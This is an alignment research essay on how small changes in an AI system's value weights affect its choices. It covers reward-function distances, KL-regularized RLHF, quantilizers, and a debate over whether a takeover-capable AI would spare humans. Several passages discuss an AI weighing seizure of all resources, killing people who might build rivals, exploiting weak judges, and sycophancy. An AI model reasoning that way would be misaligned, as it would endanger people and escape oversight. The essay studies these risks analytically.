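| Change in the weight on results | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Change in output | none | 30 more results, 60 fewer checks |
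| Loss by the old weights | none | 0.6 out of 66.6 |

The distance between weights is larger for the shift that changes nothing, so it puts the two shifts in the wrong order if what matters is their effect on the laboratory. By this measure, the system has nearly the same values after either shift. That is a fair description of how much of one thing it would give up for another, but it doesn't predict what the system will do.

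The distance between behaviours picks out the second shift, which matters to anyone who needs the checks, but it can miss a change in values altogether. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite. The first shift in the table produces this pattern. The combined plan stays on top, but checking drops from second to last. If the combined plan later became impossible, the system would choose all results, whereas with its old weights it would have chosen all checks.

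Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study agents whose behaviour varies continuously with their rewards. They prove that near-identical behaviour by two such agents puts no useful limit on how much their rewards differ, unless we know something else about the rewards.

By the old weights, the first shift causes no loss and the second a loss of only 0.9 percent. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argued for this type of measure in economics. To judge whether a firm maximizes profit, Varian would measure how much profit its choices forgo, not how far they are from the predicted choices. Similarly, a consumer may buy a very different basket of goods from the predicted one and be almost as well off. Varian suggested 5 percent as a reasonable threshold for a small loss, so even the flip from all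 checking to none, which loses 4 percent by the old weights, would count as close to optimal by those weights.

This is a good test of whether an agent serves its former aims about as well as before, but not of whether people are safe, since they may have relied on the agent's behaviour rather than its score.

### Distances between reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed other measures that compare whole reward functions, the rules that assign a score to each action in each situation. The straight-line distance between two lists of scores is an obvious measure but a poor one. Doubling every score changes the list a lot but leaves the ranking of policies the same. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that if all the scores are tiny, reversing their signs barely changes the list but reverses the ranking.

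Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difference between two reward functions as an angle. They treat each function as a vector in the space of occupancy measures, remove the part that affects all policies equally, and take the angle between what remains of the two vectors. The angle is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies alike, and 180 degrees when they rank them in opposite order. For a single choice among plans, this means listing the plans' scores under each reward function, subtracting each list's average from its scores, and taking the angle between the two lists.

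In the three-plan example, the shift from 0.49 to 0.51 turns the reward function by 13 degrees, and the one from 0.66 to 0.67 turns it by 1.4 degrees. The first shift is harmless, but it again has the larger distance because it reverses the order of checking and production, both of which rank far below the combined plan. The angle covers the ranking of all policies, including those the system has no current reason to choose, so it can reveal a change that would matter only if the options changed.

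Karwowski and colleagues also prove a counterpart of the loss bound. A reward function within a given angle of the original can reverse the order of two policies only if the difference in their scores, divided by the distance between their occupancy measures, is below a threshold. This threshold grows with the angle, up to 90 degrees, so a small angle can reverse the order only of policies whose scores are close relative to that distance.

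EPIC, the measure that Gleave and colleagues introduced, first removes *potential shaping*, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back when the agent leaves. This shaping doesn't change which policies are best. EPIC then converts the correlation between the two sets of scores into a distance from 0 to 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from following the best policy for the wrong reward, even in untested environments, as long as the comparison covers what the two policies would encounter there.

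EPIC does not use information about how the environment responds to actions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC therefore scores events outside a reward's training data, where the reward's values may be inaccurate. A large EPIC distance also does not always mean a large loss. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment where actions have no effect, so every policy does equally well under any given reward.

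The angle is closely related to STARC, a family of distances between reward functions in a known environment. A STARC distance ignores every difference that cannot affect how policies rank in that environment, including differences of scale, and measures the rest. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. The worst case covers any move to a policy that the new reward ranks at least as high, not only the move from the old best policy to the new one, so the distance can be well above zero for a shift that leaves the best policy unchanged. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss between optimal policies, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

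All these distances depend on which options they cover. With constant returns, if the system must use all 100 hours, the only thing to rank is how it divides them. The shift from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses that ranking, so the angle is 180 degrees, although the flip reduces value by only 4 percent. Adding the option of leaving the computer idle, which nobody would choose, reduces the angle to 4 degrees, because the difference between the two extremes is small compared with how much better both are than idling.

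Including the idle option also changes the angle between the people's reward and the system's. Without that option, the angle is zero before the shift, so it gives no warning. With it, the angle is 52 degrees before the shift and 56 degrees after, so it shows the disagreement in advance but barely changes when the flip occurs. To compute these angles, the laboratory would have to write down its own reward function, and Gleave and colleagues note that a comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. Developers who could compare only the system's rewards before and after the shift would find an angle of 4 degrees between them.

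## Sharper choice, more options and longer horizons

The examples so far assume a system that always picks the option with the highest score. Real systems are less reliable, and it is natural to expect that a more capable system would react more strongly to a shift in its weights. But "more capable" can mean that the system picks the best option more reliably, that it has more options, or that it plans further ahead, and each of these affects its sensitivity differently. (More resources are a separate matter, for the next section.)

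### Picking the best option more reliably

In a simple model of imperfect choice, the system can pick any option but is more likely to pick those with higher scores. Under the *exponential rule*, the chance of picking an option is proportional to exp(k × score), where k is the optimization strength. At k = 0 the score makes no difference, and as k grows the system comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring option. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system a Boltzmann optimizer. The paper's general definition of an optimizer is looser. It requires only that the expected score never fall as optimizing power rises, and that nearly all the probability go to the highest scores when power is unlimited.

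Suppose the research system chooses between 100 hours of results (A), which score w, and 100 hours of checks (B), which score 1 − w. The chance that it picks A is

exp(kw) / (exp(kw) + exp(k(1 − w))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(2w − 1))).

The table gives this chance before and after two shifts of the same size.

| k | w = 0.49 | w = 0.51 | w = 0.30 | w = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.401 | 0.411 |
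| 4 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.168 | 0.192 |
| 10 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.88 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1000 | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

For the shift from 0.49 to 0.51, the effect keeps growing with k, from one percentage point to nearly a hundred. For the shift from 0.30 to 0.32, it peaks at 2.4 points at about k = 4 and then vanishes, because a sharper system almost never picks A at either weight.

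A short derivation explains both patterns. Suppose each option provides some amount a of value A, and the weight on A rises by a tiny amount h. The option's score rises by ha, which multiplies exp(k × score) by exp(kha), or about 1 + kha. The chances still have to add up to 1, so after rescaling, each chance has grown by a factor of about 1 + kh(a − ā), where ā is the average amount of A before the change. Options with more A than average become likelier and the others less likely. The average of A therefore rises by

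kh × (the average of a(a − ā)) = kh × (the variance of a).

By the same steps, the average of any other value b changes by kh times the *covariance* of a and b, which measures how much they rise and fall together across the options. If the weight on B falls as the weight on A rises, a − b replaces a.

With the two options here, the chance P of picking A changes at the rate 2kP(1 − P). At equal weights P is 0.5, so the rate is k/2, which grows without limit as k increases. Away from equal weights, P(1 − P) shrinks exponentially as k grows, so the rate eventually falls. For a given gap between the two scores, the rate is highest when k is about 1.5 divided by that gap. When k is large, a small shift therefore matters only if the gap is no more than a few times 1/k.

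A sharper choice makes the system more sensitive overall, but only up to a point. As w goes from 0 to 1, the chance of A rises by 0.46 at k = 1 and by more than 0.999 at k = 10. It can never rise by more than 1, however large k is. From a random starting weight, a shift of 0.02 moves the chance of A by about 0.009 on average at k = 1, and by about 0.02 at both k = 10 and k = 1000. Raising k beyond 10 therefore adds almost no sensitivity on average, but concentrates it at weights where the options are nearly tied.

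The scale of the weights matters under this rule, although it makes no difference to a perfect maximizer. Doubling both weights has the same effect as doubling k. If all of a system's weights grow in proportion, it chooses more sharply but still trades one value for another at the same rate.

The response to k is also a covariance. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* uses this covariance to track how fast stronger optimization moves probability into cases where the objective is unreliable.

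The same paper (2025) shows that when k is small, the departure from the starting distribution grows only with the square of k. The direction of the change can also depend on k. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies language models that agree with users' false beliefs. If answers that agree earn less reward on average but a few earn extremely high rewards, weak optimization makes agreement rarer, while strong optimization makes it more common.

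### Penalties for leaving a reference model

The exponential rule also describes a common way of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on a reward learned from people's judgments. They usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, often the same model before RLHF. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the model may exploit errors in the learned reward.

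The penalty is a number β times the *KL divergence*. To compute this divergence, take the logarithm of the new model's probability for an answer divided by the reference's probability, and average it over the new model's answers. Write μ for the new model, π for the reference and r for the reward. Then

(average of r under μ) − β KL(μ ‖ π) = β log Z − β KL(μ ‖ π*),

where π* gives each answer a probability proportional to π × exp(r/β), and Z is the total that makes these probabilities add up to 1. The first term on the right doesn't depend on μ. The divergence in the second is zero if μ equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique best model. It follows the exponential rule with k = 1/β, starting from the reference model's probabilities. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof and notes that several fields found this result independently.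 *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the last term to measure what any other model loses. Actual training only approximates π*, and Shapira and colleagues expect a good approximation only near the end of training and with a flexible enough model.

A penalty of 0.001 corresponds to k = 1000, the last row of the table. There, a reward lead of 0.02 multiplies an answer's relative probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) says that a penalty this low leaves effectively a single solution. So having a penalty does not by itself prevent flips.

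GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that when two answers earn the same reward, training keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference, however strong the penalty is. The weight at which two options become equally likely therefore depends on the reference. If the reference picks checks 90 percent of the time and k = 100, that weight is about 0.511 on results, up from 0.50. Raising the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 then increases the chance of picking results from 1.5 percent to 45 percent. With a weaker penalty, the crossing point moves back toward 0.50.

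Xu shows how much smoothness an entropy bonus guarantees. The bonus rewards a model for spreading its choices and is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. For a single decision, the probability of any option changes by at most k/2 times the largest change in reward. At k = 1, a reward change of 0.02 can change the probability by at most 0.01, which is the change shown in the table. At k = 100, the limit is 1, which is no constraint because a probability can never change by more than 1.

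A smoother response lowers the score. At a weight of 0.9 on results, a system with k = 1 still picks checks 31 percent of the time and averages 0.65, where a maximizer would score 0.9. With two options that the reference picks equally often, the loss is at most about 0.28/k. Halving k halves the response at a tie but doubles this worst-case loss. If the best answer has probability p in the reference, the loss is at most log(1/p)/k, so the guarantee is weaker for rarer answers. For a one-in-a-million answer and k = 100, this bound is 0.14.

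Experiments give mixed results on whether the penalty's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. *CARE-RFT* (2026) finds that training without the penalty brings larger gains on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. The penalty grows without limit for words that the reference model almost never uses, and a new way of reasoning may need such words. But the penalty also preserved the model's factual accuracy and the match between its confidence and its accuracy. Earning more reward is also of little use if the reward is a poor guide to what the developers want. In *SAGE* (2026), a model trained without the penalty earned more reward in training but did substantially worse in the final evaluation.

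A penalty does not repair a poor reward either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models to please a weak judge, with penalties from 0.001 to 0.1 and with none. A stronger judge found similar exploitation of the weak judge's errors in every case. The 100-hour example shows how this can happen. If the system's weight on results is 0.9 and the laboratory wants checks, the system still picks results 99.97 percent of the time with a penalty of 0.1. The penalty smooths the response when the two options are nearly tied, but at this weight the system scores results far above checks.

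Sharpness is also a drawback when people's priorities may change later. A model trained at k = 1000 with a weight of 0.49 on results would practically never produce the option that someone with a weight of 0.51 wants. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues on similar grounds that developers who expect objectives to shift should apply preferences after training where possible.

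### Limits that cap the change without smoothing it

Some ways of weakening optimization use only the ranking of the options, and they respond quite differently to shifts in weights. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a model drafts N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues treat N as a second measure of optimization pressure, alongside k. If the reference picks results and checks equally often, then with N = 2 the chance of picking results is 0.25 at a weight of 0.49 and 0.75 at a weight of 0.51. With N = 10, the chances at those weights are 0.001 and 0.999.

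A smaller N makes the jump smaller but just as abrupt. A shift from 0.4999 to 0.5001 has the same effect as one from 0.49 to 0.51, because both reverse the ranking. A shift from 0.30 to 0.32 has no effect at any N.

Jessica Taylor proposed another limit, the *quantilizer*, in a paper presented in 2016. It ranks actions from a base distribution, such as the actions people would ordinarily take, by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains the guarantee. Restricting the choice to a fraction q multiplies the chance of any action by at most 1/q, so a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1 percent at most 100 times. This holds even for harms that the score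 leaves out entirely. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

If human researchers skip all checks in one project in 1,000, a quantilizer based on their behaviour, with q = 0.1, would skip them in at most one project in 100, before and after any shift in its weights. The exponential rule has no cap that holds for every score. At k = 100, a score lead of 0.1 multiplies an option's odds against its rival by about 22,000.

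But the guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. A quantilizer keeps rare actions rare, but a small change in weights can still make it switch between common ones. If every division of the 100 hours is equally likely in the base distribution and returns are constant, the top tenth of divisions spend between 0 and 10 hours on results at a weight of 0.49 on results, and between 90 and 100 at 0.51. The average jumps from 5 hours to 95. With the same base distribution, the exponential rule with k = 100 moves the average only from 34 hours to 66.

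The quantilizer also gives up some score. With a weight of 0.9 on results, picking from the top tenth of these divisions averages 0.86, compared with 0.9 for the best. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Safety can also erode over time as the limits for each decision multiply. If a system quantilizes three decisions in a row with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely.

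*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose the level of risk. It warns that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A quantilizing system would also have no special reason to keep the restriction when it modifies itself or builds a successor. Cross and colleagues still recommend such designs, because the alignment tests they study cannot rule out bad outcomes under unlimited optimization.

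### More options to choose from

A more capable system may also find plans that a weaker one would miss. Whether this makes it more sensitive to small changes in value weights depends on how the new plans score on each value.

Picture m outcomes evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, so that they form the corners of a regular polygon. The ratio of the weights sets a direction, and a maximizer takes the corner that lies furthest in that direction. At each border the choice jumps to the next corner, a distance of

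2 sin(π/m).

Each jump has length 1.41 with 4 corners, 0.52 with 12, and 0.06 with 100. The jumps become more frequent as they shrink, since each of the m corners is best over an angle of only 360/m degrees. If the direction starts at random and turns by one degree, the outcome moves on average by 0.016 with 4 corners and by 0.017 with 100. Adding corners therefore barely changes the average movement, but it replaces a few large jumps with many small ones.

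A new option far from the others can have the opposite effect. With the three research plans from earlier, raising the weight on results from 0.49 to 0.51 did not change the system's choice, because the combined plan (70 units of results and 60 of checks) stayed well ahead. Now suppose the system discovers a faster production method that yields 128 units of results and no checks. The combined plan leads by 64.9 to 62.7 at 0.49, but the new plan leads by 65.3 to 65.1 at 0.51, so the same shift now eliminates all 60 units of checks.

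If the new method yielded 200 units, the system would choose it at both weights, and the shift would again change nothing. The system would have dropped its checks as soon as it discovered the method, without any change in its weights.

Having more options also makes the best one harder to find. Suppose one plan scores 0.51, 1,000 others each score 0.41, and all are equally likely at k = 0. At k = 10 the system picks the best plan only 0.3 percent of the time, and at k = 100 about 96 percent. So a wider choice produces the sharp flips of a maximizer only if k is large enough for the system to find the rare best plan.

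### Planning further ahead

A system that plans ahead adds up its rewards over many steps. If γ is again the discount for each step of delay, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to

1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ).

A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If a shift in weights changes the reward by d at every step, it can change the total by up to 100d at γ = 0.99.

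A longer horizon widens the gap between the options, but it raises their total value in the same proportion, so the system doesn't become more sensitive to the weights. Suppose the system settles on either checks or results for good, and each step yields one unit of whichever it chose. Over 100 steps, with a weight of 0.49 on results, checks are worth 51 in total and results 49. The lead has grown from 0.02 to 2, but it is still about 4 percent, and a maximizer still switches at a weight of 0.50. If the system switches, people who weight checks at 0.9 lose 80 units out of a possible 90, which is 100 times the loss from a single step but the same share of what was possible.

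Under the exponential rule, a longer horizon does matter if k stays the same. The rule responds to the size of the lead, so a one-time commitment with k = 1 and γ = 0.99 behaves like a single step with k = 100, and the chance of results goes from 0.12 to 0.88. In Xu's full bound, the chance of an action in any situation changes by at most k/(2(1 − γ)) times the largest change in the per-step reward, so the effects of sharpness and horizon multiply.

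The bound describes the worst case, which can occur only if an early choice affects what comes later. If today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options, the future is worth the same either way, so only today's lead of 0.02 counts. At k = 1, the chance of choosing results then moves from 0.495 to 0.505, as it would without any planning.

A longer horizon can also move the borders, because it gives more value to plans whose benefits come late. Suppose the system can give up 9 units of results now to build a checking program that adds one unit of checks at every later step. At γ = 0.9, those later checks add up to 9 units, so the system builds the program if its weight on results is below 0.50, and the shift from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the decision. At γ = 0.99, they add up to 99 units, which moves the border to about 0.92, so the system builds the program both before and after the shift.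 If the program required giving up 99 units of results instead, the shift would reverse the decision only at γ = 0.99.

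## What a lightly weighted value receives as resources grow

A more capable system usually has more resources, such as computers, energy, and money. Call the total R, and suppose that one of the system's values has a weight of only 0.01. Whether the system devotes more resources to that value as R grows depends on the returns to that value and, even more, on the returns to everything else the system values.

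### Linear and logarithmic values

A value is *linear* if each further unit of resources adds as much as the one before. Both values in the constant-returns version of the 100-hour example are linear, so a value with a weight of 0.01 receives nothing, whether there are 100 hours or a million. As R grows, a flip reduces the old score by more units but, as before, by the same share.

A value is *logarithmic* if every doubling of the resources spent on it adds the same amount. Suppose both values are logarithmic, and the system spends a on value A and the rest on value B. It maximizes

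w ln a + (1 − w) ln(R − a).

This is the logarithm of the weighted product from earlier, so the best split is again a = wR, and each value receives a share of the resources equal to its weight. A weight of 0.01 now brings 1 hour out of 100 and 10,000 out of a million, and a shift of 0.01 in weight moves one percent of R, however large R is. Measured by the old weights, the loss from such shifts is small. A shift from 0.49 to 0.51 is equivalent to losing 0.08 percent of the resources, at any R.

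Now let A be logarithmic and B linear. The system maximizes

w ln a + (1 − w)(R − a),

and the best choice is a = w/(1 − w), as long as R is at least that large. R has dropped out. With a weight of 0.1, A receives 0.11 units whether the system has a hundred or a million, and raising the weight to 0.2 brings it to 0.25 units. All further growth goes to B.

If the roles are reversed, a value with a small weight can receive nearly all the resources. If the linear value has a weight of 0.01 and the logarithmic one has a weight of 0.99, the system spends 99 units on the logarithmic value and the rest on the linear one.

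| Returns to A and to B | A's units at weight 0.01, R = 100 | At weight 0.01, R = 1,000,000 | At weight 0.02, R = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both linear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both logarithmic | 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| A logarithmic, B linear | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.0204 |
| A linear, B logarithmic | 1 | 999,901 | 999,951 |

With ln a, the marginal return at a = 0 is infinite, so A receives something however small its positive weight. With ln(1 + a), that return is finite, and A receives nothing when competing with a linear value unless A's weight is above 0.5. If the competing value also has the ln(1 + a) form, A with a weight of 0.01 receives resources only once R exceeds 98. More resources can therefore help a lightly weighted value, but only if the system's heavier values have diminishing returns.

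### Weight times reach

Growth can also make resources more useful for one value than for another. Suppose new hardware multiplies the results from each hour by s, but every check still needs a human reader, who works no faster than before. With a weight of w on results, an hour of production is worth ws and an hour of checking is worth 1 − w. The system therefore spends its hours on results when w exceeds 1/(1 + s). This threshold is 0.5 at s = 1, 0.1 at s = 9 and 0.01 at s = 99.

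A system with a weight of 0.05 on results spends all its time checking at s = 9 and none at s = 99. It switches at s = 19, although its weights never change.

Greater reach also makes the system's choice more sensitive to small changes in a small weight. At s = 99, a shift from 0.009 to 0.011 flips the choice, and the system loses 10 percent of the value measured by its old weights. At s = 1, a shift from 0.49 to 0.51 is ten times as large but loses only 4 percent. The proportional change in the weight matters, and it is 22 percent in the first case and 4 percent in the second.

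### Whether a slight concern for humans would save them

People who study AI risk have argued for years about whether a very powerful AI that took control of the world would leave humans alive if it cared about them only slightly.

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI that doesn't care about humans at all would kill them. It could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so the Sun's greater energy is no reason to leave the biosphere alone. It would also have a reason to remove people who might build a rival. Soares added that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

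Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments with a guess that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Sparing them would mainly require the AI to expand more slowly to keep the Earth habitable, and Christiano estimated the delay at closer to a month than a year. Even a very weak preference about humans would outweigh so small a gain. Christiano observed that most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for all of humanity) on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about an even chance of killing billions, mainly because AIs that were at war with one another, or too weak to win safely, might have urgent reasons to kill.

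Christiano measures an AI's concern for humans as the share of its resources it would spend on them. An AI that would spend a billionth of whatever it has on humans behaves like the system with two logarithmic values, where both values benefit as R grows.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes a cruder argument, that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He calculates that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. An AI that had enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would give up that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, which he can afford but would give away only if he wanted to. An AI that did want to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system, because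 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would power every human body.

This argument assumes a weight of zero, and a value with zero weight receives nothing in any row of the table. Several readers pointed out under the LessWrong copy of the essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, that the argument does not address Christiano's case. Others answered that Yudkowsky was addressing only one particular bad argument. One reader noted that Arnault has given away about $100 million, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Someone replied that he has no particular reason to give it to *you*. A small budget for the weak may have many claimants, and another reader imagined every earlier generation of AI asking for a planet too.

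Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect that an AI would want all the sunlight. If training produces an AI with a hundred different preferences, at least one of them can probably always be satisfied a little further with more energy. This is the case in the last row of the table, where a linear value with a weight of 0.01 ends up with almost everything but the logarithmic value keeps its 99 units. An open-ended preference explains why an AI would enclose the Sun, but not why it would close the gap over the Earth if the gap served some other value that needs little.

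Whether that other value is strong enough depends on how the AI trades it against the open-ended one. Suppose an AI values human survival as much as the use of one star, and everything else it values is linear in resources. Leaving the Earth its sunlight uses less than a billionth of a star, so the AI leaves it. But a delay would lose the AI far more. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, puts the number of stars within reach at about 10²². Even at Christiano's lowest estimate of the loss, a trillionth of the total, the AI would lose ten billion stars, which is ten billion times what human survival is worth to it. An AI whose concern for humans grows with R would accept the delay, while one whose concern is worth a fixed number of stars would not, and "the AI cares a tiny bit" could describe either.

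Some objections to Christiano are about uneven reach. Soares argued that a capable enough AI would take people apart once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay distinguished caring a little from caring enough, since an AI that would pay $1 for human survival will not pay for an artificial habitat or give up what it could make from the Earth. As technology improves, the same matter yields more of the other things the AI values, while a person needs about as much food and air as before. The AI may therefore spare people at s = 9 but not at s = 99, even though it cares about them just as much.

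Christiano expects that a very advanced civilization would give up a negligible amount to spare people. Both sides can be right about the size of this sacrifice, since it may grow when measured in the AI's other values and still shrink as a share of all the AI owns. The disagreement is over whether those other values have diminishing returns, and nobody has good evidence about that for an AI that does not yet exist.

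Soares had a further reply, which would apply even if the AI set a budget aside. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something *like* humans, but expected it to spend the budget on an improved substitute. In the discussion under his *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could give them a future that he thought better. Two linear values then compete again within the budget, and existing humans get nothing if a substitute scores slightly higher per dollar.

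Christiano answered that ordinary kindness doesn't work like this. People who want to help a creature will usually try something else if they find that it hates the help. This seems right about most people, but it means the outcome depends on exactly what the AI cares about as well as how much it cares.

With enough resources, an AI could also act on a harmful value that has little weight. One participant asked why, if a trillionth of an AI's concern could go to protecting weak creatures, another trillionth couldn't go to enjoying their suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. He was disputing only the claim that it would probably be indifferent to them.

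### Values that need few resources

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, agrees that the most resource-hungry part of an AI's values will eventually dominate how it uses resources. But an AI might get 99 percent of the utility available to it from a very small amount of resources, and need the galaxies only for the last 1 percent. Such an AI's values are *satiable*.

Satiability matters most before an AI has taken over. Suppose an AI can either cooperate with people and receive a millionth of all resources, or try to seize everything. If the attempt fails, it gets nothing. If a millionth gives it 99 percent of its possible utility, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is better than 99 percent. If its utility is linear in resources, a chance of slightly more than one in a million is enough. Carlsmith adds that satiable values are no protection where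 takeover is easy enough, because the AI can then have reason to try for the last 1 percent.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that if even one of an AI's preferences is open-ended, the whole mixture is open-ended too. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), objects that an AI that could always use more resources need not try to take over the world to get them. Its aversion to the acts involved, or to the risk of failure, may outweigh the gain. Carlsmith says the book seems to assume that takeover has almost no downside for the AI.

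The objection is sound, but the numbers behind the table limit when it applies. With a million units, the logarithmic value contributes about 4.5 to the score despite its weight of 0.99, while the linear value contributes about 9,999. Any linear value will supply nearly the whole score once R is large enough. So an AI can be 99 percent satisfied with little only if all its values are bounded, or close to it, at the scale of resources it could actually win.

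How much people would lose likewise depends on their own values. Carlsmith points out that a little niceness toward someone does not help them much if what they value takes a lot of resources. Soares, who cared mostly about the wider universe, said it made little difference whether humanity got a spare asteroid or nothing. Carl Shulman, who sided with Christiano, replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed.

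### How much a small flaw costs

*No Easy Eutopia* asks how good a future must be to count as achieving most of what was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure this with gambles. A future is worth less than half as much as the best one if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. They conclude that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures is worth more than half as much as the best one.

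If value is linear in resources, most futures fall far short of the best feasible one simply because they use too few resources. A flawless society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value, because that is our galaxy's share of the galaxies within reach. Forethought also expects the best use of a given amount of matter to be far better than almost any other, so a civilization that filled every reachable galaxy with the second-best thing might still lose most of the value.

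An upper limit on value doesn't solve the problem if it applies to the whole universe. The universe is very large and probably contains other civilizations, so humanity moves the total only slightly along the value curve. The curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so the view is linear in practice.

If the limit applies only to the difference that humanity makes, a modest civilization can get near it. But suppose good and bad things have separate limits of equal size, and a happy society around one star is more than halfway to the limit for good. Then a civilization of 10²² stars in which one part in 10²² is bad contains a whole star system's worth of bad, which is more than halfway to the limit for bad, so its total value is less than half of the best possible. An AI with logarithmic values and a weight of 10⁻²² on something cruel would devote that one part in 10²² of its resources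 to it. On this view, a slight weight on cruelty can therefore forfeit more than half of the possible value, by the same arithmetic that lets a slight weight on kindness save the Earth.

Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit makes the view much more forgiving. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible, because a future with a million galaxies of exactly balanced good and bad would then be no better than extinction, but adding one small happy society would make it nearly ideal.

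They also offer a simpler model, in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, so a single factor near zero makes the whole product close to zero. If there are five factors, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the average future is worth only about 0.03.

These factors are drawn at random, but an optimizer does not choose at random. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel, warns against assuming that a target is unlikely to be hit because it is narrow. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people deliberately build them.

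In the product model, slightly wrong weights lose little value. Suppose each of the five factors rises in proportion to the resources spent on it. The best plan then gives each a fifth of the resources. A system that maximizes the weighted sum of the factors' logarithms, with a weight of 0.16 on one factor and 0.21 on each of the others, loses less than 3 percent of the best plan's value. If the weight on that one factor falls to 0.01 and the other four share the rest equally, the system loses 88 percent.

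## Goodhart's law when every value is included but the weights are wrong

The wrong weights in the five-factor model defined a *proxy*, an objective that a system optimizes in place of the one that matters. Goodhart's law is the best-known warning about proxies, but much of the theory behind it concerns proxies that leave something out. Only part of that theory applies to proxies that include every value but get the weights wrong.

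### What the law says

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. The usual version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Exam scores, for example, give some indication of what students know until the stakes are high enough that students cheat.

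*Embedded Agency* lists four forms of Goodhart's law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The *regressional* form requires only an imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. A basketball team that drafts by height alone gets tall players, but not the best ones. In the *extremal* form, optimization leads to outcomes unlike those in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. This form is harder to anticipate because a system's behaviour can change sharply as it becomes stronger.

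Wrong weights can cause the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Among ordinary research projects, the well-funded ones produce more results and do more checking, so almost any positive weights give much the same ranking. But once a system uses all of its 100 hours well, it can produce more results only by checking less. The ranking of its remaining options then depends on the weights, and two sets of weights that gave the same ranking of every past project can give opposite rankings of these options.

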